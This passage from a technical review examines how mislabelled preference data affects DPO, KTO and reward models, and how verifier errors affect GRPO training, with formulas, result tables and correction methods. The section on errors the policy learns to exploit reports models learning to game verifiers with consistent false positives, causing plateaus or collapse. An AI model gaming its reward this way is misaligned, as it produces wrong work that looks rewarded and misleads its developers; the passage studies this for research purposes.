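With 20% of labels flipped, DPO lost 11 points on GSM8K but only 1.5 to 2.5 points on helpfulness and harmlessness. With 30% flipped, it still far outperformed the SFT model, which scored 47.7%, on the planning questions. Based on Im and Li's theory, these differences may arise because some tasks have more clearly separated answers, but none of these papers measured separation.

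The results for noise-aware losses are even less consistent. rDPO performs as its theory predicts in simulations with a known correct answer. In *Reliability-Weighted Direct Preference Optimization*, its relative error was about 0.23 lower than DPO's under random flips and 0.11 lower when flips depended on the features of the answers. Results with language models are more mixed. *CompassDPO* (2026) flipped up to 30% of the labels in a safety dataset and found that cDPO and rDPO slowed the decline in performance but still did noticeably worse at higher flip rates. On the planning questions, a version of cDPO that used graded labels scored 73.4% at a flip rate of 10% and 70.6% at 30%, about 9 points below ordinary DPO each time.

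Some of the apparent robustness has little to do with noise. In *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models*, Dr. DPO ranked 58.8% of pairs correctly after 40% of labels had been flipped, compared with 55.3% for cDPO. But Dr. DPO was already ahead by 66.2% to 63.5% without any flips, so noise cost the two methods similar amounts. (Some labels in the original dataset were probably wrong too, which could explain part of that first gap.)

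Cho and colleagues tested several methods on Qwen2.5-1.5B at four flip rates. These are win rates on 80 Vicuna prompts against DPO trained on the original labels:

| Method | 5% | 10% | 20% | 30% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| rDPO | 49.4 | 46.9 | 35.0 | 26.9 |
| Dr. DPO | 51.3 | 46.3 | 43.1 | 33.8 |
| ROPO | 55.6 | 55.0 | 65.0 | 56.9 |
| PLC-DPO | 66.9 | 65.6 | 71.3 | 61.9 |

ROPO and PLC-DPO withstood the flipped labels, but rDPO did not. With only 80 prompts, however, the standard error is over 5 points, which may be why ROPO and PLC-DPO appear to improve when the flip rate doubles from 10% to 20%. The table also omits ordinary DPO at the same flip rates, so we can't tell whether rDPO helped or hurt. In the same paper's broader comparison, across 57 combinations of dataset, model and benchmark, rDPO did better than ROPO. It averaged 55.5% against DPO, second only to PLC-DPO, while ROPO came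 last with 46.7%.

Errors with a pattern are harder to correct, and a correction designed for a different kind of noise can give worse results than no correction. *Learning Where It Matters* (2026) flipped labels according to answer length, which made shorter answers look better. Once 20% or more of the labels were wrong this way, Dr. DPO did worse than ordinary DPO.

### Letting a second model check the labels

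A model used to filter wrong labels out of its own training data can reinforce its own mistakes. Zhang and colleagues address this with collaborative reward modelling, in which two reward models train side by side. In each batch, each model selects the pairs with the lowest loss, and the other model trains on them. The researchers kept 80% of pairs when up to 20% of labels had been flipped, and 70% when 40% had been flipped. Both models also progress from easy pairs to hard ones during training, so that neither falls far behind the other.

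They compared this with a standard reward model and with versions of cDPO, rDPO and ROPO adapted to reward models. These are the average percentages of pairs that each model ranked correctly over five tests:

| Reward model | No flips | 20% flipped | 40% flipped |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 72.6 | 67.8 | 62.8 |
| cDPO | 72.6 | 69.9 | 61.9 |
| rDPO | 74.1 | 70.0 | 62.3 |
| ROPO | 73.2 | 69.7 | 57.7 |
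| Collaborative | 76.9 | 74.2 | 68.2 |

The three noise-aware losses gained about 2 points at a flip rate of 20%, but at 40% all of them did worse than the standard loss. The true error rates are higher than these flip rates because some labels were already wrong. Im and Li cite estimates of 25% to 30% for HH-RLHF, one of the training sets. If 25% are already wrong, flipping 40% at random brings the total to 45%, which leaves little signal.

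Filtering worked better when two models filtered data for each other than when one filtered its own. With 40% of HH-RLHF labels flipped, the standard reward model scored 64.4% on RewardBench, a separate test of reward models. A model that filtered its own data scored 67.6%, two models that filtered for each other scored 72.3%, and adding the easy-to-hard order raised this to 74.4%. KTO's saturation resembles self-filtering because the policy's own rewards determine which labels count, so by analogy it should help with noise, but less than an independent check would.

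The method also works with DPO, using two policies in place of the two reward models. It won an average of 76.3% of comparisons across three tasks and three flip rates, against 71.6% for rDPO, the best of the other DPO variants. It requires training two models, but the developer keeps only one. Two 3-billion-parameter Qwen reward models trained this way beat a single 7-billion-parameter one, 77.2% to 73.0%, but used slightly more compute.

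### The indirect evidence for KTO

An ablation in the original KTO paper comes closest to testing the effect of KTO's saturation. Replacing the logistic curve with log σ, which keeps a large weight on good answers that the model fits badly, removed most of KTO's lead over DPO on UltraFeedback. This is consistent with Ethayarajh and colleagues' view that KTO suits noisy preferences better than DPO does, but they did not measure or vary the noise, so the explanation remains a hypothesis.

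*SeaPO* (2025) compared DPO and KTO on pairs in which the rejected answer was chosen at random from the remaining answers and might also be correct. DPO's results fluctuated slightly, while KTO's improved modestly. When the researchers made the rejected answers clearly wrong, DPO gained almost 4 points, and KTO did better still. This suggests that KTO is less sensitive to uninformative pairs, but such pairs are a different problem from reversed labels.

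Cho and colleagues compared a paired version of KTO with DPO on the original UltraFeedback labels. Averaged over seven benchmarks, the paired KTO won 49% of comparisons on Qwen2.5-1.5B, 57% on Phi-2 and 51% on Qwen2.5-7B. They left KTO out of the table on flipped labels, where a comparison would have been most useful.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down data also has a weakness that preference pairs avoid, which is that a small error rate can make a large share of the rarer label wrong. Suppose the correct labels for 10,000 answers would be 2,000 likes and 8,000 dislikes, and 10% of users click the wrong button. The data then contains 2,600 likes, of which 800 (31%) are wrong, and 7,400 dislikes, of which 200 are wrong. The recommended setting would give each like 2.8 to 4.3 times the weight of a dislike, which amplifies the less reliable label. A developer with data like this would benefit from checking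 a sample of the likes by hand before raising λ_D.

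## What do wrong rewards do to GRPO?

GRPO gets its rewards from a verifier or reward model rather than from stored labels, but the verifier or reward model also makes mistakes. If the mistakes are random, right answers still get higher rewards than wrong ones on average, so training moves in the right direction, but more slowly. Systematic mistakes can do far more damage because the policy can learn to exploit them.

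### How often verifiers are wrong

A false positive is a reward for a wrong answer, and a false negative is a reward withheld from a right one. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) compared 58 studies of these errors and found that which error is more common depends on what the verifier checks. Programs that compare a final answer with an answer key are mostly too strict. On maths problems, at least 99% of the answers they accept are right, but they accept only 86% to 93% of right answers, often rejecting the others because of an unexpected format. On general science questions, they accept only 35% to 58% of right answers.

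Language models used as judges are more often too lenient. On MATH-500, one judge accepted 33.6% of wrong answers and rejected 16.2% of right ones. A rule-based checker accepted no wrong answers but rejected 10.4% of right ones. Unit tests, which run a program on sample inputs, also accept wrong programs when the inputs cover too few cases.

Nearly all these rates come from fixed sets of answers, and they can change as the policy changes. Gupta and Joshi cite a verifier without an answer key that caught 68% of a weak model's wrong answers but only 17% of a strong model's.

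### How random errors shrink the advantage

Let ρ⁺ be the share of wrong answers that the verifier rewards, and ρ⁻ the share of right answers that it rejects. Suppose these errors depend on nothing except whether the answer is right. A right answer then earns an average reward of 1 − ρ⁻ and a wrong one earns ρ⁺, so the difference between them is

J = 1 − ρ⁺ − ρ⁻

J, which statisticians call Youden's index, is 1 for a perfect verifier. Dr. GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward but doesn't divide by the standard deviation. Subtracting the mean doesn't change the difference between the rewards for right and wrong answers, so random errors multiply the average update by J.

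In GRPO, the errors also change the standard deviation. If the policy's true success rate is p, the average noisy reward μ and its standard deviation s̃ are

μ = ρ⁺ + J · p and s̃ = √(μ(1 − μ))

In a large group, the average advantage of a right answer exceeds that of a wrong one by J/s̃. Without errors, the gap would be 1/s, where s = √(p(1 − p)). The errors therefore multiply the average update by J · s/s̃, as El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2026) prove in *Noise-corrected GRPO*.

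Take a success rate of 25%, with ρ⁺ = 0.1 and ρ⁻ = 0.2. J is 0.7, the average reward is 0.1 + 0.7 × 0.25 = 0.275, and the standard deviation is 0.447. The advantage gap is 0.7/0.447 = 1.57, compared with 1/0.433 = 2.31 for a perfect verifier. The update keeps 68% of its strength, nearly all of the loss coming from J. At other success rates, the standard deviation matters more:

| True success rate | Gap, perfect verifier | Gap, ρ⁺ = 0.1 and ρ⁻ = 0.2 | Strength kept | Rewarded answers that are wrong |
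|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 4.59 | 2.05 | 45% | 70% |
| 25% | 2.31 | 1.57 | 68% | 27% |
| 50% | 2.00 | 1.41 | 70% | 11% |
| 95% | 4.59 | 1.65 | 36% | 1% |

Random errors keep the standard deviation of the rewards from getting small, which cancels much of the extra weight that GRPO gives to very hard and very easy prompts. On the hardest prompts, most rewards go to wrong answers, but the average update still favours right ones because a right answer is eight times as likely to be rewarded as a wrong one.

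Individual groups vary a lot around these averages. If all eight answers in a group are wrong, a perfect verifier gives them equal rewards, so their advantages are all zero. With ρ⁺ at 0.1, at least one answer is rewarded in 57% of such groups. If exactly one is, its advantage is +2.65 and the others get −0.38 each. Each of these updates is pure noise, though they cancel out over many groups because any of the eight answers could have been rewarded. DAPO's filter removes only groups whose rewards are all equal, so it would keep these.

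### When J reaches zero

If a verifier rewards half of all right answers and half of all wrong ones, J is 0 and its rewards contain no information about correctness. If it rewards 40% of right answers and 60% of wrong ones, J is −0.2, and the average update makes wrong answers more likely.

Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, turn this into an equation for how the policy changes over time. They treat training on one prompt as a competition between right and wrong answers. If q is the share of wrong answers and η is the learning rate, then

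dq/dt = −η · (J/s̃) · q²(1 − q)²

J is the only factor on the right that can change sign. When J is positive, wrong answers eventually disappear, and verifier noise affects only how fast this happens. When J is negative, wrong answers take over. Rad and colleagues also trained Qwen2.5-3B on Python problems with artificially corrupted rewards. Accuracy on held-out problems rose when J was above zero and fell when it was below.

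With clean rewards, the share of wrong answers eventually falls in proportion to 1/t², where t is training time, but with any false negatives it falls only in proportion to 1/t. Cutting the remaining errors to a tenth therefore takes about 3.2 times as much training in the first case and 10 times as much in the second. The difference again comes from the standard deviation. Under a perfect verifier, it shrinks as the policy masters a prompt, which makes the last few mistakes count heavily, whereas false negatives keep it large.

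Real runs stop long before this limit, so a delay usually means a worse model. According to Gupta and Joshi, the Python runs with J at 0.3 ended at 16.0% when most errors were false negatives and 14.6% when most were false positives, against 20.8% with clean rewards. The advantage gap formula may explain why false positives did more harm here. At a success rate of 20%, a false positive rate (ρ⁺) of 0.1 and a false negative rate (ρ⁻) of 0.6 give a gap of 0.82, and swapping them gives 0.63.

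A KL penalty, which the equation leaves out, can make some of the loss permanent. El Mansouri and colleagues prove that with the penalty, training on noisy rewards settles at a lower success rate than training on clean ones. In their idealised model, the final success rate p satisfies

log(p/(1 − p)) = log(p_ref/(1 − p_ref)) + J/(β · s̃)

where p_ref is the reference model's success rate. Starting from 25% with β at 1, clean rewards lead to a success rate of 81% and the noisy ones in the example to 57%. With β at 0.04, as in DeepSeekMath, both exceed 99.9%. The permanent loss is therefore negligible in this model unless the penalty is much stronger than usual.

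Measured drops in accuracy vary far more than J can explain. El Mansouri and colleagues trained several small models with Dr. GRPO on MATH, flipping rewards at random with ρ⁺ = 0.3 and ρ⁻ = 0.4, which gives J = 0.3. Llama-3.2-3B lost 0.2 points, while Qwen3-4B fell from 52.2% to 24.9%. Gupta and Joshi point out that the training used no ratio clipping, and that restoring it in a short test raised the noisy baseline by about 6 points, so the lack of clipping probably caused part of the damage.

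### Flipping one answer or a whole group

How errors cluster matters as well as how common they are. Suppose the verifier gets every verdict in a group backwards, so each reward r becomes 1 − r. The standard deviation stays the same and every advantage changes sign. If this happens to a share f of groups, the average advantage is

(1 − f) · A + f · (−A) = (1 − 2f) · A

Flipping every reward in 20% of groups leaves 60% of the signal. Flipping the rewards of individual answers at the same rate also gives a J of 0.6, but it affects more groups. At a flip rate of 10%, whole-group flips leave 90% of groups unchanged, while individual flips leave only 43% of groups of eight unchanged. Groups with identical rewards give no signal, and whole-group flips don't change that, since eight rewards of 0 become eight rewards of 1.

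Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026), in *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, tested both kinds of error with GRPO on MBPP, a set of short Python problems. The reward was the share of three unit tests that a program passed. They flipped 10% of the test results in four patterns and measured the final models with accurate tests:

| Test results that flipped together | Qwen3 8B | GLM4 9B |
|---|---|---|
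| None (clean rewards) | 88.4 | 88.4 |
| All tests for all answers in a group | 88.3 | 89.5 |
| One test for all answers in a group | 88.1 | 86.9 |
| All tests for one answer | 86.3 | 83.5 |
| Each result separately | 85.2 | 86.4 |

Errors that affected the whole group did less harm, as expected from the arithmetic, although most of these settings had only one or two runs. The researchers then varied the rate of whole-group flips for Qwen3 8B. The model's average score over two late evaluations stayed within 1 point of the clean result at flip rates up to 20%, was 2 points lower at 30%, and was much worse at 40% and above. The 95% interval at 20% ran from a loss of 2.9 points to a gain of 1.8, so the true loss could be larger than the measured one.

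The noise in this experiment was easy to tolerate because it flipped the rewards of whole groups and was redrawn each time a problem came up again. A problem that got reversed rewards in one pass would probably get correct ones in the next. But a real checker that rejects a right answer because of its format will do so every time. When Plesner and colleagues replaced the unit tests with a language model that predicted their results, the best score fell from 90.0% to 87.1% with a 30-billion-parameter model and to 70.4% with a 4-billion-parameter one. These were single runs, and the two models differed in the kind of errors they made as well as the number.

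Real errors probably fall somewhere between the two patterns. Gupta and Joshi cite a correlation of 0.53 between a checker's failures on eight answers to the same prompt, though part of that correlation may only reflect how hard the prompt was.

Some of the evidence for robustness comes from PPO. In an experiment by Lv and colleagues, which Gupta and Joshi summarise, Qwen2.5-7B reached 72.0% on MATH-500 with the rewards reversed on 40% of questions, and 75.9% without reversals. Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with only 30% reversed, even though J is 0.4 at that rate. These figures don't transfer directly to GRPO. If eight answers to a question are all wrong and a reversal gives each a reward of 1, GRPO's advantages are all zero. If PPO's critic predicts 0.4 for the same answers, PPO pushes up the probability of all eight.

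### When the answer key is wrong

Unlike a random flip, an error in the answer key makes the verifier reject every right answer to that question, so ρ⁻ is 1 and J is −ρ⁺. If 30% of the policy's wrong answers match the key, J is −0.3 for that question, and it stays negative however often the question comes up. Suppose a fifth of the keys are wrong in this way and the rest are perfect. The average J over the dataset is then 0.74, but training on a fifth of the questions still pushes the policy towards wrong answers.

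Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, tested the worst case by training Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO on maths problems whose answer keys were that model's own mistakes. Earlier researchers had used the same data and found little loss, but Zhu and Kang rechecked the supposedly wrong keys and found that 16.4% were right. After they removed those, the model trained on the remaining 12,769 problems scored lower than one trained on clean data, by 9.0 points on MATH-500, 10.0 on AIME and 8.5 on AMC, another maths competition. It did no better than a model rewarded for any answer in the required format.

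The wrong answer keys were easy for the policy to match because they were answers it already tended to give. Its average reward during training was 149% higher than with clean data. But when allowed several attempts at each problem, the policy trained on wrong keys solved fewer problems than it had before training.

Similar results can lead to such data being called "destructive" and GRPO being called "robust". In Zhu and Kang's experiments, accuracy was 1.5 points lower when 10% of the answer keys were wrong and 9.8 points lower when all of them were. A 1.5-point loss would be well within the uncertainty of Plesner and colleagues' results. The studies differ more at high error rates, where randomly flipping fewer than half of the rewards still leaves a signal that favors correct answers, but wrong keys do not.

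The mistakes people make when building a dataset can be common enough to make a model less accurate. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset for translating questions into database queries, and found that 62% needed correcting. Five models with 32 to 685 billion parameters were 5.7% to 12.1% less accurate when trained on the original examples than on the corrected ones.

In a much-discussed result that seems to contradict this, Qwen2.5-Math-7B gained 21.4 points on MATH-500 from completely random rewards, for which J was zero, compared with 29.1 from correct ones. According to Gupta and Joshi, the gain largely vanished on AIME 2025, whose problems are newer than the model, and other model families improved little or got worse. The model had probably seen MATH-500 during pretraining, since it could reconstruct the rest of 54.6% of the problems when given the first 60% of each,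 while a Llama model managed 3.8%. Researchers still disagree about why random rewards helped, but the result is a poor reason to trust noisy rewards elsewhere. The problem is widespread, because 44 of the 46 training studies in the synthesis used a Qwen model.

### Errors that the policy learns to exploit

The policy can make a consistent error more likely to recur, but not a random one. In *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*, Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) studied this difference on arithmetic problems, where a program can check every answer perfectly. They built known mistakes into a second verifier and used it to train Qwen3-1.7B-Base and OLMo3-7B with DAPO. With a perfect verifier, both models improved from about 20% to about 90%.

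Moderate random errors slowed training but had little effect on final accuracy. Consistent false negatives did much the same, even when the verifier began by rejecting nearly every right answer, because the policy learned to write right answers that it would accept. (If a verifier rejected every answer in some subject, there would be nothing to learn from, and progress there would stall.)

Consistent false positives were far worse. Accuracy levelled off well below the clean result in some runs and collapsed to almost nothing in others. Gupta and Joshi report final accuracies of 64.3% for one run that levelled off and 0.6% for one that collapsed, compared with 85.6% with clean rewards.

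In one of the plateaus, the false-positive rate reached nearly 100% by about step 50. Once the verifier rewards every answer, right or wrong, no group provides a learning signal and training stops. In the formula, ρ⁺ has risen to 1 and J has fallen to zero. An estimate of J from before training would have missed this, because the policy's learning raised the error rate.

Whether training stalls or collapses depends largely on whether the wrongly rewarded behaviour tends to occur in right or wrong answers. Egashira and colleagues measure this by averaging the advantages that a perfect verifier would give to answers with that behaviour. In a group of two right answers and six wrong ones, the true advantages are +1.73 for each right answer and −0.58 for each wrong one. If four answers show the behaviour and both right answers are among them, the average is +0.58. Rewarding the behaviour then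 also rewards much of what makes answers right, and accuracy tends to level off. If all four are wrong, the average is −0.58, and training on the false rewards drives out correct reasoning. Behaviours that were rare at the start and had a negative average tended to disappear before they could do harm.

The initial error rate was therefore a poor predictor of the results. In one comparison, Egashira and colleagues made the verifier strictly more accurate by halving the range of wrong answers it accepted, but the results got worse. The remaining errors all pushed the policy's answers in the same direction. Chance also plays a part. In another study that Gupta and Joshi review, five of ten training runs on MATH collapsed, though all ten used the same language-model judge.

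Occasional checks with an accurate verifier help. When Egashira and colleagues used one every tenth step, the runs that had plateaued were only delayed. To prevent a collapse, they had to use it every second step, and in most cases the policy still kept the behaviour that the flawed verifier rewarded while also learning to solve the problem.

These results come from simple arithmetic tasks in which the researchers chose the verifier's mistakes, so the causes are clear. A real verifier may have several weaknesses at once, and nobody would know in advance which ones the policy could learn to exploit.

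### Reward models and near-ties

A reward model's errors cause a separate problem because its scores are not just 0 or 1. Suppose it scores four answers 0.49, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.51. The mean is 0.50 and the standard deviation is 0.0071, so the advantages are −1.41, 0, 0 and +1.41. Scores of 0, 0.5, 0.5 and 1 would give the same advantages.

If the four answers are equally good, the differences of 0.01 are errors, and GRPO trains on them as strongly as on real differences. On a prompt with scores of 0, 0, 1 and 1, where the standard deviation is 0.5, an error of 0.01 would move an advantage by only about 0.02. The same error has about 70 times as much effect when the answers are nearly tied. Near-ties should become more common as the policy improves and its answers become more alike.

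A trained reward model gives the same text the same score each time, and its small errors probably follow patterns, such as scoring longer answers slightly higher. Unlike random errors, these would not cancel out over many groups. GRPO divides by the standard deviation of each group's scores, so whenever the answers to a prompt nearly tie, a slight bias toward length becomes a strong push toward longer answers.

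Dr. GRPO avoids the problem because its advantages here would be −0.01, 0, 0 and +0.01. The recipe from Liu, Liu and colleagues divides by the standard deviation of the whole batch, which also keeps the advantages small when scores are nearly tied. Turning the scores into 0 or 1 with a threshold helps only when all the scores fall on the same side of it. If the threshold lies between 0.50 and 0.51, the top answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and the other three get −0.58.

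The noise studies offer little evidence of how much this matters in practice. El Mansouri and colleagues trained with real reward models but first converted the scores to 0 or 1.

### Correcting the rewards

If a developer knows how often a verifier makes each kind of mistake, they can adjust the rewards to compensate. Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*, propose two ways of doing this. The backward correction replaces each observed reward r̃ with

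r̂ = (r̃ − ρ⁺)/J

With ρ⁺ = 0.1 and ρ⁻ = 0.2, an accepted answer gets a corrected reward of 0.9/0.7 = 1.29 and a rejected one gets −0.1/0.7 = −0.14. The verifier accepts 80% of right answers, so their average reward is 0.8 × 1.29 − 0.2 × 0.14 = 1. It accepts 10% of wrong answers, so their average is 0.1 × 1.29 − 0.9 × 0.14 = 0. Both averages equal the true rewards, much as rDPO's loss averages to the clean-label loss when some preference labels are flipped. But dividing by a small J increases the variance of the rewards, and the developer has to know both error rates.

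The forward correction needs only the false-negative rate, ρ⁻. It weights accepted answers by ρ⁻ and rejected ones by ρ⁻ − 1, here 0.2 and −0.8. The average weight is 0.8 × 0.2 − 0.2 × 0.8 = 0 for right answers and 0.1 × 0.2 − 0.9 × 0.8 = −0.7, or −J, for wrong ones. On average, the update has no direct effect on right answers and makes wrong ones less likely. Since probabilities sum to 1, this moves the policy in the same direction as the clean update.

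To estimate the false-negative rate, ρ⁻, during training, Cai and colleagues use a small language model to recheck a random sample of rejected answers. If the checker accepted 800 answers and the small model overturns 20 rejections in a 10% sample, there are probably about 200 false negatives in total, and ρ⁻ is about 200/(800 + 200) = 0.2.

Neither correction would have any effect if applied to the rewards before GRPO normalises them. Subtracting a constant from every reward and dividing by another does not change how many standard deviations each reward is from the group mean, so the advantages stay the same. Cai and colleagues therefore insert the corrected values after normalisation.

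They trained four models with a rule-based checker and its natural errors, then averaged accuracy over six sets of maths problems:

| Model | Checker alone | Language-model judge | Checker, rejections rechecked | Forward correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 31.6 | 27.0 | 30.1 | 33.7 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | 50.8 | 49.6 | 51.2 | 53.2 |
| Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct | 15.9 | 8.7 | 14.1 | 17.3 |
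| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 41.1 | 29.6 | 39.3 | 43.1 |

The forward correction scored 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than the checker alone. Simply overturning the rejections that the small model disagreed with lowered accuracy for three of the four models, presumably because it replaced some false negatives with false positives. Using a language model as the only judge did even worse, and left Llama below the 12.6% it scored before training.

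The corrections helped much more when the artificial errors depended on the answer's format. The checker accepted 20% of wrong answers and rejected 5% of right ones in one kind of format and 45% in the other, always giving the same verdict on the same answer. Without correction, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B fell from 20.3% to 17.6%, although J was positive for both kinds of format. It reached 31.2% with the backward correction and 31.9% with the forward one. This is good evidence that the corrections can help even when their assumption of random errors fails, and that a positive J doesn't guarantee progress.

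El Mansouri and colleagues use the backward correction but also replace GRPO's divisor. They start with the variance of the corrected rewards, subtract the part that comes from the verifier's errors, and take the square root. In the running example, the variance is 0.407 and the errors account for 0.219 of it, which leaves 0.1875. The square root is 0.433, the same standard deviation that a perfect verifier would have given, so the advantage gap returns to 2.31. In a small group, the variance estimate is rough and can even be negative, so they set a minimum for it.

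The researchers estimated the error rates of real reward models on a fifth of the training data, using known right answers, half of which they had deliberately made wrong. AceMath-7B-RM accepted 2% of wrong answers and rejected 39% of right ones. With this reward model, the correction raised Llama-3.2-1B's accuracy on GSM8K from 52.5% to 59.2% under Dr. GRPO, the largest gain in the paper's tests with real reward models. Other gains on GSM8K were between 2.3 and 4.5 points. On programming problems, with a reward model that accepted 53% of wrong programs, the gains were 1.5 and 0.1 points.

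It is unclear how much of this comes from removing noise. Because the experiments used one pair of error rates for all prompts, the correction in Dr. GRPO just multiplies every advantage by 1/J, which is equivalent to a higher learning rate and a weaker KL penalty. (Egashira and colleagues say much the same of Cai and colleagues' method.) This would explain why, in a test with artificial noise, the corrected Llama model beat the same model trained on clean rewards, 71.0% to 65.7%. El Mansouri and colleagues suggest that the correction acts as a regulariser, but the learning rate may have been too low for the clean run.

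The paper's results for ordinary GRPO show, by accident, how much scores can vary by chance. By the paper's algebra, correcting the rewards but still dividing by their standard deviation leaves GRPO unchanged. A version that did this scored 72.8% with one reward model, while uncorrected GRPO scored 76.5%. Unless the code differed in some other way, these were two runs of the same algorithm, though the paper presents the drop as proof that the divisor needs correcting too. The 3.7-point gap is larger than the full correction's gains over uncorrected GRPO, which were 2.7 and 2.8 points with the two reward models.

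Corrections that rely on an average error rate help little when the answer keys themselves are wrong. Zhu and Kang gave half their maths problems wrong keys and supplied the forward correction with the true error rates, but it did no better than plain GRPO. Dr. GRPO, DAPO and two other variants did not improve consistently on plain GRPO across the benchmarks either. All of them stayed 3.1 to 7.3 points below GRPO on clean data. On the database queries, the forward correction made one model significantly worse. Only fixing the data worked in these experiments.

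### The same verifier with DPO and KTO

Gupta and Joshi's table of training results lists no DPO or KTO run, so it can't show which method copes best with a given verifier. Some of the difference follows from arithmetic, though. Suppose a developer uses the verifier with ρ⁺ = 0.1 and ρ⁻ = 0.2 to build pairs for DPO, each with one accepted and one rejected answer to the same prompt. If the errors are random, the pairs divide as follows:

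| True success rate | Right answer preferred to wrong | Wrong answer preferred to right | Both right or both wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 68% | 2% | 30% |
| 5% | 29% | 1% | 70% |

Very few pairs are reversed, because a reversal requires both a false positive and a false negative. Most of the damage comes from pairs that provide no information about correctness. Experiments that flip 10% or 20% of preference labels therefore exaggerate how often such a verifier reverses pairs, and they leave out the uninformative pairs. For KTO, 27% of the answers labelled desirable would be wrong at a success rate of 25%, and 70% at a success rate of 5%.

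In offline DPO and KTO, a wrong verdict from the verifier stays in the dataset, and training repeats it on every pass. GRPO gets new verdicts throughout training, so random errors tend to average out. But online training, with GRPO or DPO, can also lead the policy to new verifier mistakes, while offline training can learn only those already in the data.
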